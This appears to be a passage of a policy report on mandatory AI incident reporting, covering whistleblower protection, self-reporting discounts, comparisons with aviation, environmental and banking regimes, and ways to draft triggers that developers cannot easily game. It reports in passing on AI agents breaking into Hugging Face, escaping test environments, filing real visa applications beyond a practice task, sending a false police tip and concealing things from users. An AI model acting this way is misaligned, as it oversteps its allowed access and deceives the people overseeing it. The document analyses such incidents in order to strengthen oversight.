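*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used posts on X instead of news reports. It collected more than 183,000 posts containing transcripts or screenshots of conversations with AI, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a model had acted against its user's wishes, concealed something or shown related behaviour. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold while posts discussing the subject grew 1.7-fold, so publicity doesn't explain all of the rise. Incidents may have risen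 because more people were using AI agents for longer tasks. Screenshots can be faked, and people who post on X about AI are not typical users. But the method finds minor incidents that developers have no duty to report and journalists would ignore.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees can report things that outsiders can't see. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, and the media and industry regulators about 13% each. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%, although detecting fraud is much closer to their jobs. The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

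Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities. Money affected whether employees came forward. In health care, where American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

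A similar reward would be a weaker incentive under the state AI laws. Even 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, less than many researchers at frontier laboratories earn in a year. An employee who reported that a company had misled investors could instead seek an award from the SEC, which pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million, but the award would depend on whether investors were misled, not on the danger to the public.

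An incident is also more likely to come to light when more people know about it, though the effect is smaller than simple arithmetic suggests. If each witness independently had a 2% chance of speaking up, someone would do so 18% of the time with ten witnesses and 87% of the time with 100. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, yet California's motor vehicle department learned of it from another agency. Colleagues often assume that someone else has reported a problem, or that the company already has.

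### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company, which holds most of the documents, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

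The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover contractors, or a programmer who happens to notice an escaped agent. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency, but many worrying events in AI aren't violations. If the state was right that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach, an employee who revealed it early would have needed to show a reasonable belief in a catastrophic danger to be protected.

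SB 53 also lists who may receive a whistleblower's report: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who works on safety and has the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators or even the Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI tested these limits within the law's first year. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

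The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way the company communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company with dangerous models has to control who shares what, even with a trusted evaluator, and METR's work for OpenAI covered agreed subjects. But managers can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass them. The messages, the exact policy and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who broke it would help settle the matter, but none of them is public.

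SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct, because METR isn't among the recipients the law lists. They would probably have to show that they had also raised a protected concern with a manager or the authorities, and that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

Five weeks later OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Assessors who work inside a company depend on its staff to tell them where to look, and employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing rules on what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

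## Penalties, protection for those who report, and excessive reporting

Employees who expect to be fired for speaking up will keep quiet, and companies likewise consider what they could lose by reporting an incident. Audits and whistleblowers make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered. Lawmakers can also change how much a company loses by reporting.

A developer reports when R ≤ q(F + D), where R is the loss from reporting, q is the chance of exposure, and F + D is the fine and other losses that follow exposure. The hypothetical developer stood to lose $61 million if exposed, so when reporting cost $30 million, it would report only if the chance of exposure was at least 49%. If reporting cost $5 million, that threshold would fall to 5/61, or about 8%. With reporting still at $30 million, a $300 million fine would lower the threshold about as much, but few legislatures would agree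 to a fine that large.

### A discount for owning up

One way to lower R is to punish companies less when they report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to do this without encouraging carelessness. Suppose an incident carries a $20 million fine and the authorities discover 10% of incidents. A company that says nothing pays $2 million on average. If the state charges self-reporters slightly less than that, reporting is cheaper for every company.

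An incident still costs the company almost $2 million, so the company has nearly as much reason to prevent one as before. The state doesn't have to spend money tracking down companies that come forward. Those companies face a certain, modest fine instead of a small chance of a very large one, which is better for any company that dislikes risk.

A discount larger than that can discourage companies from taking precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $500,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 30 percentage points. If an incident costs a self-reporter $2 million, the precaution saves an average of $600,000 a year and is worth buying. If the state lowers the fine so that an incident costs the self-reporter only $1 million, the precaution saves $300,000, and a company that cares only about money won't buy it.

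An AI developer would probably need a larger discount, because a report can also drive away customers and investors. A regulator may therefore have to choose between encouraging reports and encouraging care. It also has to guess the chance of discovery, which differs between companies and incidents.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, avoids the problem by offering no reduction in fines for self-reporting. It doesn't fine developers for incidents, but it fines large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, and an honest incident report may be the best evidence of a violation. The EU AI Act comes closer to Kaplow and Shavell's proposal, because national authorities fining a provider of a high-risk system must consider whether the provider itself notified them of the infringement.

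### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The best-known protection for people who report is in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and within four months had handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA.

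Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, passes urgent hazards on and publishes its findings. The FAA has promised not to ask for the original reports, and its rules bar it from using them for enforcement.

The FAA may still learn about a mistake from someone else, such as a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The pilot can then produce the returned strip as proof of having reported. The FAA may record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

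- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the competence to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

Reporting a violation therefore requires little more of a pilot than filling in a form. It doesn't make the FAA more likely to find out about the violation, and it removes most of the punishment if the FAA does. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA tells people not to send in reports of these, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names still attached.

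Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. A voluntary system run by the regulator will get few reports if people fear that the regulator will fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that a country that wants to both learn and punish may need separate systems. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

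By one estimate, the FAA receives reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Hitting a bird is rarely anyone's fault, which presumably makes it easier to report.

### Where the comparison with pilots fails

An individual pilot who reports mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear because it controls the licence. An AI developer is a firm, and most of what it could lose by reporting is outside the regulator's control. Suppose fines and official scrutiny account for only $4 million of the $30 million that the hypothetical developer would lose by reporting. If the state waived all of that, the developer would still lose $26 million through lost customers, lost investment and lawsuits, and would report only if the chance of exposure were at least 43%.

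Removing names also works less well for AI developers than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report about a missed altitude could come from almost any of them. Very few companies train frontier models, so a description of what a model did may be enough to identify its developer. A publicly traded company may also have to tell investors about a material incident that it reported to the state in confidence.

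The FAA's conditions would also fit an AI developer badly. A company with thousands of employees would struggle to go five years without a violation, though a pilot can go a whole career without one. It is also harder to decide whether a company's violation was inadvertent, since one team may have ignored a risk that another had warned about.

The biggest difference is that NASA collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody and excludes accidents. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident in the American AI laws require actual harm, so NASA would treat most of these events as accidents and withhold its protection. The aviation record therefore supports a voluntary channel for near misses more than it supports leniency under the existing mandatory rules. Such a channel might suit individual engineers, whose position is more like a pilot's. Some airlines and other organisations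 already send NASA copies of reports they have collected from their own staff.

### Did companies that confessed clean up?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a closer comparison to the AI case because its policy applies to companies. Since 1995, its Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for a company that finds a violation through its own monitoring, discloses it in writing within 21 days, corrects it, usually within 60 days, and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The company must come forward before the agency would probably have found the violation anyway. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

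The discount might have attracted mainly careless companies that wanted lower penalties. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that hadn't. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had an identical record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years.

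| Change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, possibly chance |
| Air-pollution inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |

The 20% fall amounts to about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. Regulators could therefore take disclosure as a good sign from a facility with a clean record, but could infer little from it if the facility had a bad record. Inspectors seem to have recognised this, because they cut back visits only for facilities with clean records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that the lighter enforcement was warranted.

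The facilities reported their own accidental releases, to the same public register whose figures sometimes disagreed with the EPA's air monitors. Some of the fall could therefore reflect fewer reports instead of fewer accidents. But facilities that had just set up internal audits would more likely have found extra releases than missed them, so the improvement is probably real.

Companies also tended to disclose minor violations. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that authorities had caught breaking environmental law. Companies were more likely to use the policy for reporting violations, such as missing paperwork, than for serious emissions or permit violations. An AI developer might similarly admit that it published a document late but not that a model had escaped.

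The same study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led companies to use the policy, but earlier research cited by Toffel and Short found more disclosure at facilities that regulators had recently scrutinised. The results may differ because the studies compared different companies. If the authorities had already caught every company in the control group, most of those companies had presumably been inspected too, which would make an effect of inspections hard to see.

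Regulators can undermine a penalty discount for self-reporting by treating a self-report as a reason for suspicion. The EPA never promised fewer inspections to companies that disclosed violations, and a former agency lawyer told Toffel and Short that staff tended to see a disclosure as a "red flag".

### When high fines produce useless reports

A regulator can raise the fine for failing to report, but a very high fine can produce so many reports that they stop being useful. Banks, for example, must report customers' transactions that look like money laundering. American regulators fine them for missing a criminal transaction but not for reporting an innocent one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models what happens as these fines rise.

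Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. The bank sees warning signs in 90% of the criminal transfers and 10% of the legal ones, so 180 transfers look suspicious, 90 criminal and 90 legal. If it reports only those, investigators get a short and useful list.

The bank must also decide whether to report the 820 transfers without warning signs. Ten of them are criminal, so each has a 1.2% chance of being money laundering. Suppose that investigators, who concentrate on reported transfers, would uncover laundering in an unreported one only 2% of the time. The bank's chance of a fine for leaving out one of these transfers is then about 1 in 4,200. If a report costs $100 to file, the bank leaves the transfer out if the fine is below about $420,000. Above that, it is cheaper to report all 820.

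Investigators then receive 1,000 reports and learn no more than if they had received none. In the model, they put effort into each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is criminal. If they uncover 80% of the laundering on a list where half the transfers are criminal, they uncover only 16% on a list where a tenth are. They would catch about 72 of the 100 criminal transfers with selective reports, but only 16 with universal reports or with none.

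Fines can also be too low. If it costs the bank $100 to examine each transfer, a fine below about $67,000 wouldn't persuade it to do so. Takáts finds that the best fine falls as the crime becomes more harmful. The government puts more effort into investigating harmful crimes, which makes a fine more likely, so a smaller one is enough. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less useful.

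In a 2006 draft, Takáts compared the model with American figures. Fines from the Treasury's financial-crime agency for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered barely changed. One false report named Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

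These trends fit the model, but a few national totals can't prove it. The attacks of September 2001 changed the priorities of banks and investigators while the fines were rising.

A more careful study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), suggests otherwise. It used confidential Italian data to follow banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly when the authority took some action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Both findings may be right, because an inspector can criticise a bank for pointless reports as well as missing ones, whereas a fine for missed cases only encourages banks to report more.

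### Unnecessary data-breach notices

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an example from outside banking. Since May 2018 it has required organisations to tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. There is no fine for reporting too much, but failing to report can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

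In Britain, then an EU member, the regulator soon received more breach reports than it considered necessary. About three months after the GDPR took effect, the Information Commissioner's Office was receiving 500 telephone reports a week and considered a third of them unnecessary or below the threshold, according to IT Pro's *Companies "over-reporting" data breaches as ICO takes 500 calls per week*. Pinsent Masons' *GDPR 72 hour reporting window* reports that over the first nine months the office closed 7,771 matters without further action, or 66% of the breaches reported. DataIQ's *ICO one of the busiest regulators in EU as cases soar* gives a later figure of more than 82% for reports that required no action from the organisation.

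The first of these figures is the best measure of excess. A notice that leads to no action may still have been correct, because the company may already have fixed the problem, and the regulator can use minor breaches to spot patterns. But unnecessary notices add to the regulator's workload. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons told DataIQ that the volume of notices had caused a backlog, so organisations could wait longer for a decision.

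Fear of fines can't be the whole explanation. Britain received an average of 1,276 notices a month, compared with 307 in France, 170 in Italy and 94 in Spain, although all four countries had the same law and the same maximum fines. British companies may have misunderstood the rule and reported too much, or Spanish companies may have been hiding breaches. The counts alone can't show which country's reporting was more accurate.

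### Would AI developers report too much?

The American AI laws are unlikely to cause excessive reporting, because they cover narrow categories of incidents and impose small fines. Developers must also explain why an incident qualifies, and that work discourages doubtful reports much as Takáts' fee would.

The European rules are more likely to lead to excessive reporting, because they cover breaches of fundamental rights as well as physical harm, and the fines are larger. If a provider of hiring software isn't sure whether a biased result counts as a reportable incident, it will probably report it, just as companies reported doubtful data breaches.

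A developer could also report too much on purpose. Suppose it has had 80 escapes from its test environments, one of which was dangerous. If it files 80 short reports in the same flat wording, it has complied with the law, but a small office may take months to find the report of the dangerous escape. This would be misreporting, because the reports together would give a false picture even though each one was true. Takáts' banks over-report out of fear, while this developer would do it to hide something, but the regulator would receive a similar mass of reports in both cases.

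### What confidentiality protects, and from whom

Keeping reports secret lowers R more than a discount can, because it keeps them from customers, investors and rivals. The codified text of SB 53 on the legal research site Counsel Stack exempts incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and employees' protected reports from California's public-records law. CalMatters' *SB 53* adds that the state must set up a confidential way for large developers to submit summaries of those assessments.

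The Attorney General and the emergency office may still send the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The emergency office also sends the Legislature a yearly summary of incidents, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

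California's arrangement is roughly the reverse of NASA's. NASA withholds the reporter's identity from the regulator and tells the public what it has learned, whereas California officials can see the developer's name but the public cannot see the report.

| | NASA aviation reports | EPA Audit Policy | SB 53 incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually reports | An individual | A company | A company |
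| Is reporting required? | No | No | Yes |
| Who receives the report | An agency with no power to punish | The regulator | The state's emergency office |
| Can the state use it to punish the reporter? | No, except for crimes and accidents | Yes, with a reduced penalty or none | Yes |
| What the public sees | Findings without names | Researchers obtained records on request | A yearly summary without names |

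Confidentiality does not stop the Attorney General from using a report as evidence (see the last column). A developer's lawyer may therefore be cautious about the report's wording, even though no journalist will read it.

Security is another good reason to keep reports secret. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain. A full report might include the agent's memory, permissions, available tools and message log. The experts warned that such reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A state office holding detailed incident reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target, so the reports need protection from hackers as well as from records requests.

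The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the reports. Suppose a developer reports an incident but could leave out its worst detail. Leaving it out saves $3 million in scrutiny and costs $20 million if somebody notices, so the developer omits the detail when the chance of being noticed is below 15%. If the report is confidential, only a few officials could notice, and the chance might be 10%. If the report is public, rivals, researchers and the developer's own employees can all compare it with what they know, and the chance might be 30%.

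With these figures, the developer includes the detail in a public report and omits it from a confidential one. But it might never file a public report, because publication would raise R from $5 million back towards $30 million. Confidentiality can therefore lead to more reports, each less complete.

How complete reports need to be depends on their purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested before the legislature passed SB 53, recommended reporting mainly as a way to monitor AI's effects after release and to find gaps in the state's existing powers. An office can tolerate some omissions if it receives many reports and wants to learn which kinds of failure are becoming common. But to judge whether one company handled a dangerous incident properly, it needs the missing detail and would have to get it from someone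 other than the company.

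## Drafting a reporting rule that is harder to game

Fines, discounts and confidentiality influence a company only if it accepts that it has something to report. California's officials concluded that OpenAI had nothing it was obliged to report after its test agents broke into Hugging Face, so those incentives never applied. A differently worded law would have required a report, and some wordings leave a company much less room to interpret the law in its own favor.

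### One breach, three triggers

Only one SB 53 category could have covered the breach. It applies when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, points to advanced abilities in a high-risk field such as biology or hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security.

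A legislature could also avoid such judgments by basing the duty to report on a specific fact. For example, a developer might have to report any case in which its model gains unauthorized access to a computer system that the developer doesn't control, whether during training, testing or use.

| | SB 53's deception category | Arnold and Llerena's trigger | Access trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer's lawyers | The developer, under definitions an agency can refine | The developer, but the system's owner can contradict it |
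| Is the breach reportable? | No, according to the state | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Contents | Dates, reasons, a short statement, whether use was internal | Also the test's safeguards, how the company detected the event, and similar earlier events | Model, system entered, times, data reached |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | A simple notice, then a full report once the event is over | 72 hours from the first evidence of entry |
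| How to avoid it | Find one condition that fails | Call the event expected or the failure trivial | Keep poor logs, or dispute what counts as entry or permission |

SB 53 joins its conditions with "and", while Arnold and Llerena join theirs with "or". In the earlier example, the three deception conditions had chances of 60%, 80% and 40%, and all three held only 19% of the time. The chance that at least one holds is

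1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.95.

A company could still try to avoid the broader trigger by listing a breakout as a possible outcome in every test plan and then calling the breakout expected. That argument would have been risky for OpenAI, which has called the breach unexpected and must now answer California's claim that it was foreseeable. The weaker part of the proposal is the phrase "a failure of safety or security", which could describe almost any software bug. Arnold and Llerena accept a wide trigger because the reports would be short, and they want an agency to refine the trigger through regulations.

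The access trigger doesn't require anyone to determine what the model was trying to do. OpenAI's notice would have been due by 23 July, long before anyone outside the company could judge whether its models had been deceptive. Hugging Face could have confirmed that it never gave permission. But a developer could hire a contractor to run its riskiest tests and argue that the contractor's incidents aren't its own, or argue that everyone has permission to use a wiki that anyone can edit.

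A rule about access would also miss some events a regulator would want to know about. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The website was open to the public, so the model arguably accessed nothing without permission.

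In October three US agencies published a definition that fits this case better. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The practices are voluntary, so nobody has yet had a reason to game the definition. If it became law, a company could argue that an action wasn't significant. It could also blame a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, because the definition excludes actions directed by an attacker.

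The better rule probably combines a short list of events that a company must always report with a general clause for events its drafters did not foresee. The list might include an AI entering someone else's system, disabling a monitor, or contacting an outside organisation without instructions. A clear trigger leaves companies fewer excuses for not reporting but does not guarantee that they will report, as the American rule on workplace amputations and hospital admissions showed.

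Any of these triggers fails if it covers the wrong people. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that University of Toronto researchers showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Nobody running such a worm would be a frontier developer. A reporting duty on whoever operates an agent would reach further, but it would cover a very large number of small businesses, few of which would know about it.

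### A short notice, then a full report

A company that must send a complete report within days has an excuse to send a vague one. A rule can remove that excuse by first requiring only the date of the incident, the systems involved and whether the danger is over, and by setting a fixed deadline for the rest. The European rules work roughly like this. Article 73 of the AI Act lets a provider file an incomplete first report, and the Commission's draft template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause.

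The template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A company could report whichever made the incident look shorter.

The date of detection matters most, because deadlines usually run from it. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Almost all of the delay came before detection, and a deadline that runs from detection would not have shortened that part. If a report must give the dates of both the incident and its detection, the regulator can at least see the gap and ask why the company's monitoring was so slow.

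A full report also depends on preserved evidence. Article 73 requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Without such a list, a company could delete logs on its ordinary schedule and truthfully report that it couldn't establish the cause.

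### Returns that must say "none"

If companies only have to file when they have an incident to report, it is unclear what it means when a company files nothing. A mandatory quarterly return, even if the answer is "none", distinguishes a company that forgot to file from one that stated it had nothing to report. If that statement is false, investigators have a document to work with. American employers must already enter zeros on their annual injury summary if nobody was hurt, and the 2021 federal order on automated-vehicle crashes required companies to file monthly even if they had nothing to report.

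This would be easy to add to SB 53, since large developers already send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. So few companies are involved that one official could call each one whose report was late.

Companies would soon learn to write "none to our knowledge". The return should therefore also ask how hard they looked. A regulator could then correct the misleading counts in the earlier example of two developers, one that detected eight incidents and one that detected four. If they monitored 80% and 10% of their agents' activity, the best simple estimates of their totals are

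8 / 0.8 = 10 and 4 / 0.1 = 40.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that customers trust flying because the government knows how safe it is per mile.

The estimate assumes that unmonitored activity is as risky as monitored activity. OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests show how wrong that assumption can be. A developer should therefore have to report its monitoring coverage separately for training, dangerous-capability tests and internal use. It should also report how many tests it ran, including unpublished ones.

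### Written reasons for not reporting

SB 53's reporting section doesn't require companies to record a decision not to report. A legislature could require a dated, one-page explanation whenever a company decides that a serious event isn't reportable. The company would keep the page and produce it on request, as a European provider must when it concludes that its system isn't high-risk.

The duty to write a report has to be triggered by a fact the company can't easily dispute, or the company will decide that the event wasn't serious enough to write up. Suitable triggers include an emergency shutdown of a test, a complaint from an outside organisation, or a top score on the company's own severity scale. The federal practices advise developers to have such a scale ready before an incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain after the Hugging Face breach why the deception category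 didn't apply, and officials could have tested that explanation instead of announcing only that the breach fell below the threshold.

A small office could check these pages by sampling. If a company writes 40 pages in a year and five are indefensible, a random sample of ten has a 78% chance of including at least one of the five. The company may have its lawyers write every page and then claim legal privilege, so the law should require a separate factual document that privilege doesn't cover.

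### Minimum standards for looking

Counts and explanations help only if the company monitors for incidents. In an earlier example, the developer preferred not to know about incidents because the cost of reporting them made monitoring unprofitable.

A duty to monitor changes the developer's incentives. The developer loses $0.5 million per incident by monitoring, so it will monitor if it expects to lose more than that by not monitoring. A $1 million fine would be enough if inspectors noticed missing monitoring more than half the time. They are much more likely to notice missing monitoring than a hidden incident, because they can ask to see the monitor running.

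Arnold and Llerena also want minimum requirements for risk assessments. For capability tests, these would have to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools.

The drawback of a fixed minimum budget is that companies may do no more than it requires, and an amount that was generous in 2026 could be far too small two years later. A standard that rises automatically would stay adequate for longer. For example, the rule could require at least the budget the developer gives its own paying customers.

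### A named executive's signature

An anonymous corporate statement lets everyone involved assume that someone else checked it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty for doing so wilfully.

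For AI developers, the statement about controls is probably the more useful of the two. OpenAI's leaders did not hear about everything staff noticed before the breach. An executive who had to certify that such information reached leaders would have had a personal reason to ask what on-call engineers were finding.

The evidence that certification works is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies' manipulation of accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell significantly, while companies made more use of business decisions that flatter profits, such as cutting research spending. They seem to have switched to a method that carried less risk under certification. The study also can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the Act's other reforms and the scandals.

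Investors may not have learned much from the signatures either. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of nearly a thousand of the largest companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no detectable market reaction, whether or not a company's executives certified on time.

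Convictions are also hard to get. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in the fraud. Having to sign a "none" return would probably make an AI developer's executives ask more questions, but few of them would go to prison over a false one. It would also give them a reason to prefer narrow wording, so the form has to set the questions.

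### Power to revise the definitions

Companies find the gaps in a definition faster than legislatures close them. According to California Assembly analyses, an earlier text of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, while under a later text the Department of Technology would only advise the Legislature on whom the law should cover.

The statute on Counsel Stack gives the Office of Emergency Services a narrow power to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of California's incident-reporting standards, provided the federal standards are at least as strict. This may soon matter because, according to Hoefer, a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has asked a senior official to design a reporting process. But the designated federal rule need not require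 reports to California, so the state could receive fewer reports even under a stricter standard.

Full rulemaking power also has drawbacks. Companies would lobby the agency instead of the legislature, with fewer people watching, and developers can't build monitoring systems around a definition that changes every few months. A sensible limit would let the agency freely change what goes into a short notice but leave fines and the most burdensome duties to legislators.

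### How far the current proposals go

The proposals disagree about how much to leave to the companies. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues warn that rules written too early may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They therefore defend SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state verifies them. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports. These jobs give them unusual knowledge of the subject, and some of them now have a stake in it.

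California's government has moved further from self-regulation. On 18 November it released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which a September executive order commissioned. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, under which the state rather than companies would set baseline standards for every AI developer. The state would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

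State-set standards would address the incentive not to look, which the Carnegie approach leaves mostly to later laws. But the Governor's announcement doesn't say which new incidents would count, and a wider reporting duty would be just as easy to dispute if it kept SB 53's style of definition. The proposals are only recommendations, but governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

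GovAI's brief is the most specific about incidents. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious ones. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU rules also lack a requirement for outside investigations, and they do not require routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

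### Cost, secrets and unread reports

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping mandates would burden developers and might "not produce information that's all that useful". He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The burden argument is strongest against long reports for every event and much weaker against a short notice, especially from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

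The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, answers the objection by proposing mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures. Under that proposal, reporting the Hugging Face breach would probably have been voluntary again.

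Thierer also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. The Future Society's Caroline Jeanmarie replies that a company can show a court that it behaved reasonably if it took part in safety monitoring and acted on what it learned. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what engineers knew and when. That record helps a careful company, as Jeanmarie argues, but hurts one that ignored its own warnings. A safe harbour can reduce the legal risk of reporting, but one that is too generous would also protect companies that ignored their warnings.

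Trade secrets are a weaker objection to incident reports than to published documents, because California already keeps the reports out of public records. A notice of when a model entered which system reveals almost nothing about how the developer trained it. A rival could learn something about the pace of research from counts of test runs, so a regulator would have to keep those confidential too.

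Critics also doubt that small state offices can use the reports, which is a good reason to prefer factual triggers. An office with few staff can't determine whether a model deceived anyone, but it can check whether a return arrived and whether the owner of a breached system gives the same account. California will also be able to get outside help, since Newsom has now signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI certifiers and auditors.

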